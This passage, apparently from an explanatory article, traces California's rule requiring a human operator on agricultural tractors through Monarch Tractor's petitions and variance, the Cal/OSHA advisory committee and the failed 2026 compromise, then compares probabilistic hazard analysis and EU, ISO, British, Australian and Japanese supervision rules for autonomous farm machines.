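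In December 2021, Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors, offered much more specific conditions, which are listed in the Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board*. The manufacturer would first test the technology for 500 hours or a year with an operator on the tractor. It would then run another 500 hours of tests, covering all four seasons, with an operator on site who received an alert whenever the tractor detected an obstacle. The technology could advance from each stage only if there had been no accidents or close calls. Signs would warn people at every entrance, and the tractor would have emergency stop buttons on both sides and at the rear.

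Even if both stages went perfectly, 1,000 hours would be compatible with an underlying rate of one close call every 333 hours. The condition would also give manufacturers a reason not to report close calls, since a single one would delay the product. A better test would require them to report every close call and show that they had fixed its cause.

Monarch also proposed that the tractor stop before anyone came within 7 feet (2.1 m). In a vineyard with rows 2 m apart, a worker in the next row may already be that close, hidden behind the vines. The tractor would have to detect people through the leaves, where cameras and laser scanners are least reliable.

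Cal/OSHA again recommended refusal because there was too little evidence that the tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. The Board's staff wanted an advisory committee to discuss alarms, emergency stops, restarts, sensor maintenance and supervision. In June 2022 the Board refused the petition by four votes to three (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). Two members with union ties criticised Monarch for leaving unions out of its trials. Little argued that the best way to protect a person is to remove them from a hazardous situation. This is true of the driver but does not address the concern about people on foot.

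### Empty fields and Monarch's trial

In August 2024, Cal/OSHA said in a memo that farms could run driverless tractors if no workers were in the "zone of danger". Cal/OSHA rules protect employees, so an employer breaks section 3441(b) only if running a tractor without an operator exposes an employee to harm, which cannot happen in an empty field.

This interpretation suits machines that already work away from people. GUSS, a Californian company, makes orchard sprayers that run without workers nearby because of the chemicals they spray. Its chief operating officer told Rice Farming that one person in a pickup beside the field watches up to eight sprayers on a laptop. This ratio is larger than any tested in the tractor trials, but it is the company's own figure and does not show how long stopped machines wait.

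The memo is much less helpful for crops that need many workers. Workers walk beside machines to harvest lettuce and broccoli and to lay irrigation lines, and a robot that carries trays for strawberry pickers has to work near them. The memo also withdrew Cal/OSHA's general opposition to changing the rule, but it set conditions for using driverless machines around people. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* objected that machines already working in other states far exceed those limits.

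Monarch's trial should have shown how a driverless tractor behaves around workers. Cal/OSHA had given the company a temporary experimental variance, which is permission to break a rule under controlled conditions to collect evidence. According to The Robot Report, the variance covered two vineyards, Wente and Crocker & Starr. In autonomous mode the tractors could go no faster than 3 mph, and extra safeguards came on when anyone was within 10 m. A camera above the hitch cut power to the attached tool if somebody got too close.

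No workers were in the fields while the tractors drove themselves, so five years of driving produced no data on how safe the tractors are around people. Without encounters between people and tractors, there would be no injuries however bad the sensors were. The trial could still show whether the tractors stayed inside their boundaries and how often they stopped needlessly, but neither was the Board's main concern.

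Monarch could have safely collected some of the missing evidence by testing with dummies that step out between vines, crouch or lie in the row. If a tractor detected the dummy in all of 300 tests, its miss rate in those conditions would probably be below 1%. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 tests without a miss, so dummy tests are better for finding a bad system than for proving that one is extremely good.

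### What the committee heard

The Board set up its advisory committee in November 2024, five years after its staff had first suggested one. It included growers, manufacturers, unions, academics and regulators, and it held three rounds of meetings in 2025, along with a field demonstration in Salinas. By June, Cal-OSHA Reporter (2025) was describing "little consensus". The staff's report to the Board that November offered four options:

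| Option | What it would allow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines only | Light, low-powered, slow robots in fields with people | Excludes the tractors most growers want |
| Staged testing | Tests with a safety driver or an observer nearby | Copies a system designed for cars on public roads |
| Approval before sale | Machines that Cal/OSHA has reviewed, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses | Cal/OSHA may be too slow to review them |
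| No new rule | Empty fields, plus variances granted case by case | Only Monarch had been through the variance process |

Using small machines makes safety less dependent on sensors. A 300 kg robot moving at 1 m/s has about 150 joules of kinetic energy, while a six-tonne tractor at 8 km/h has nearly 15,000. If the robot fails to detect someone, it will probably knock or bruise them, whereas the tractor could kill them. A speed limit alone would protect people less, because a heavy tractor can crush someone even at walking pace.

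Growers and manufacturers objected most to the two options that involve testing and approval. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers predicted that hundreds of applications from dozens of companies would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) warned that a process based on the state's rules for driverless cars could take nearly ten years. Connie Bowen, a farm technology investor, said young companies raise money on 18-month timelines and would fail if they had to wait a year or more for a permit.

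Bowen also thought that relying on variances would increase the risk to farmworkers by delaying machines that protect them from rollovers and pesticides. Karen Carte of Agtonomy, which makes a driverless platform and had applied for a variance, preferred no new rule. The industry therefore agreed that the present rule was bad but disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Larry Jacobs, an organic vegetable grower, told the Board that his staff loved the equipment and that it had reduced back-breaking work.

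Rob Carrion, who represented a union of equipment operators on the committee, wanted more information on incidents and near misses before any decision. Shutske and other safety researchers asked for a combination of design standards, near-miss recorders, virtual boundaries, warnings to workers, and a performance review of each model meant to work near people.

Miiller had raised the central difficulty at the committee's first meeting. According to Agri-Pulse, he said growers need data to update the law but have to collect it under that law. He proposed an interim period in which the machines could work while California gathered its own data. His point is fair, but the ban only partly explains why the data is missing. Other states allow these machines, so manufacturers could have recorded encounters with workers there and had an independent party check the results.

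An interim period would also be hard to justify if the only people at risk were workers who had little say in it. It would be more acceptable if it began with small machines, or with a safety driver on large ones, and if a serious near miss automatically paused the trial. This would collect the missing data at lower risk than a general permit, and sooner than if every model had to be approved in advance.

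### The ban survives 2026

The two accounts of the Board's meeting in November 2025 differ. AEM says the Board declined to vote on the committee's recommendation and told the committee to find a faster solution. Agri-Pulse reports that the chair, Joe Alioto, said the report was only for information and that no decision would come soon. Either way, the rule did not change. In spring 2026, Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* still listed August 2025 as the committee's last meeting and gave no date for the next.

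Farm groups and manufacturers turned to the governor's office and the legislature. They and legislative leaders agreed on a compromise that would have allowed driverless farm machines throughout the state. Farms would have had to report how they used the machines, any injuries or incidents, and any workers the machines displaced. However, the legislature left the measure out of the employment bill it passed on 31 August, according to the California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026). The Farm Bureau, which is a party to the dispute, blames opposition from labour.

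Reporting under the compromise could have given the committee much of the information it lacked, if farms had also recorded the hours machines worked near people. Better injury data still might not settle the dispute. As the clause on displaced workers suggests, a union can accept that a tractor is safe and still object that it eliminates a driver's job.

According to the Cal/OSHA Standards Board, Monarch's variance was valid for up to five years from 6 August 2021, so it expired in August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it. Even with an extension, another year in empty vineyards would not have provided the missing evidence.

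The rule also affects machines very different from a tractor. *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County’s vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) describes robots that treat vines with ultraviolet lamps instead of sprays. These robots could reduce workers' exposure to chemicals, but the light can injure skin and eyes, so designers need a way to estimate that risk before anyone is hurt.

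### Estimating risk without accidents

Hazard analysis breaks a possible accident into steps and identifies what could go wrong at each one. In the MeSAPro project, researchers at the University of Lincoln in England applied it to robots used in soft fruit farming. *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots* (2024), by Leonardo Guevara, Muhammad Khalid and colleagues, covers picking fruit, carrying it, monitoring the crop, and treating plants with ultraviolet light.

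The group represented each encounter between a person and a robot as a set of states, with probabilities of moving from one to another. For example, a person might approach, and the robot might then detect them or fail to. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the chance that the encounter ends in an injury. By changing how often each part of the safety system fails, the researchers could see which failures matter most.

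An earlier paper by the group, on ultraviolet treatment alone, covers people who approach the robot even though nobody is supposed to be there. The same problem can arise under California's empty-field interpretation. An irrigation worker may enter the field an hour after the tractor starts, so the farm still needs a way to keep people out or detect them.

A simplified example shows how the method works. Suppose somebody walks towards a robot that is treating strawberries with ultraviolet light. There is a 20% chance that they miss or ignore its warning light. The robot's detector misses 2% of people, and when it does detect someone, the lamps fail to switch off once in 1,000 times. Half of the people who reach the working lamps are injured. The chance of injury per encounter is

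0.2 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001) × 0.5 = 0.0021, or about one in 480

The next table shows what happens if the designers add a second detector that misses 5% of people, or if workers become careless.

| Change | Chance of injury per encounter |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 480 |
| Second detector, whose misses are unrelated to the first one's | 1 in 5,000 |
| Second detector, but leaves hide 1% of people from both | 1 in 870 |
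| No second detector, and workers ignore the warning light 60% of the time | 1 in 160 |

The second detector cuts the risk by 90% if the two detectors fail independently, but by less than half if leaves can block both. Adding sensors of the same kind may therefore help little, and the receivers used at the mushroom farm could help more than another camera. Workers who have seen a robot stop for them a hundred times may also start to ignore its warning light, and in this example ignoring it triples the risk.

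The method is better at comparing designs than at predicting the number of injuries, which depends on how often people approach. At one injury per 480 encounters, 20 encounters a year would produce an injury about every 24 years, and 200 would produce one about every two and a half years. The Lincoln study is theoretical, so its probabilities also need checking against real encounters. The near-miss records that Shutske and the unions want could supply the number of encounters and the failure rates.

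### Where other rules put the supervisor

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, allows remote supervision. It binds the companies that put machines on the market. Ordinary tractors fall mainly under a separate law on farm vehicles, so the regulation matters most for purpose-built field robots.

The regulation defines supervision of an autonomous mobile machine as remote and "non-permanent". The supervisor therefore does not have to watch all the time. Constant supervision would cancel the robot's cost advantage on a small farm. The machine must give the supervisor an accurate view of its operation and surroundings, and alert them to dangerous situations that need their intervention. It must also either work in an enclosed area with protective devices or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles by itself.

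Supervisors may use this function only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position. They may do so only when they can see the area where it works, directly or on a screen, and the machine's protective devices are working. Steering a robot around an irrigation pipe and sending it back to work seems to go beyond these uses, so a manufacturer that offers this capability would probably have to meet the separate requirements for remote control.

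ISO 18497 is voluntary, but manufacturers often use such standards to show that they meet legal requirements. According to Berg, the 2018 edition required machines to detect people and obstacles, stay within their working area, and check that the hazard zone was clear before moving. It also required that a local or remote operator be able to supervise the machine and start or stop automated work. The Board's staff noted that this edition set no specific benchmarks, so two machines could both comply yet differ greatly in how reliably they detect people. The current edition, from 2024, has four parts, covering design principles, obstacle protection, operating zones, and ways to verify that the protection works.

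Britain and Australia leave more decisions to farmers. The 2023 British code of practice, BS 8646, advises users of autonomous machines in farming and horticulture to assess the risks of each site and job. Australian grain growers and machinery dealers published an industry code in 2021 that divides responsibilities among manufacturers, suppliers and farmers. Neither code is law, but employers in both countries have a general legal duty to protect people from the risks their work creates. A farmer who ignored the relevant code might find it hard to show that they had met that duty.

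Japan's agriculture ministry issued guidelines for robot tractors in 2017 and has since revised them. They were based on a plan with three levels: automatic steering with a driver on board, driverless work that someone watches from in or beside the field, and remote supervision. The original guidelines cover the second level. The person watching must keep the tractor in sight and be able to stop it in an emergency, but may drive another tractor in the same field at the same time.

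| Rule | Where the person must be | What they must be able to do | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 3441(b) | At the controls, or within 10 feet of some furrow-guided machines at up to 2 mph | Drive and stop the machine | Yes, where employees are exposed |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Anywhere, with a direct or on-screen view | Receive alerts; start, stop or move the machine to safety | Yes, on manufacturers from January 2027 |
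| ISO 18497 (2018 requirements) | Nearby or remote | Supervise, start and stop automated work | No |
| British code | Depends on the risk assessment | Control the risks identified for that site | No, but employers' general duties do |
| Australian code | Depends on the machine and the farm's risk assessment | Carry out the user's share of the safety duties | No, but employers' general duties do |
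| Japanese guidelines (2017) | In or beside the field, with the tractor in sight | Stop the tractor in an emergency | No |

Even a supervisor who can see the tractor remotely is too slow to prevent most collisions, because it travels several metres before they can react. Supervisors are more useful in deciding whether a stopped machine can safely restart. Somebody may be clearing a blocked tool or standing behind a wheel, where a forward-facing camera will not show them. Deere lets its tractor restart by itself after a stop for dust, but not after a stop for a person, which is sensible as long as the dust did not hide anybody.

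The EU regulation also prohibits a machine from operating when its supervisory function is inactive. A robot that loses its connection would then have to stop, even if its own sensors were working. On farms with poor mobile coverage, this could often strand working robots, and somebody would have to drive out to them.
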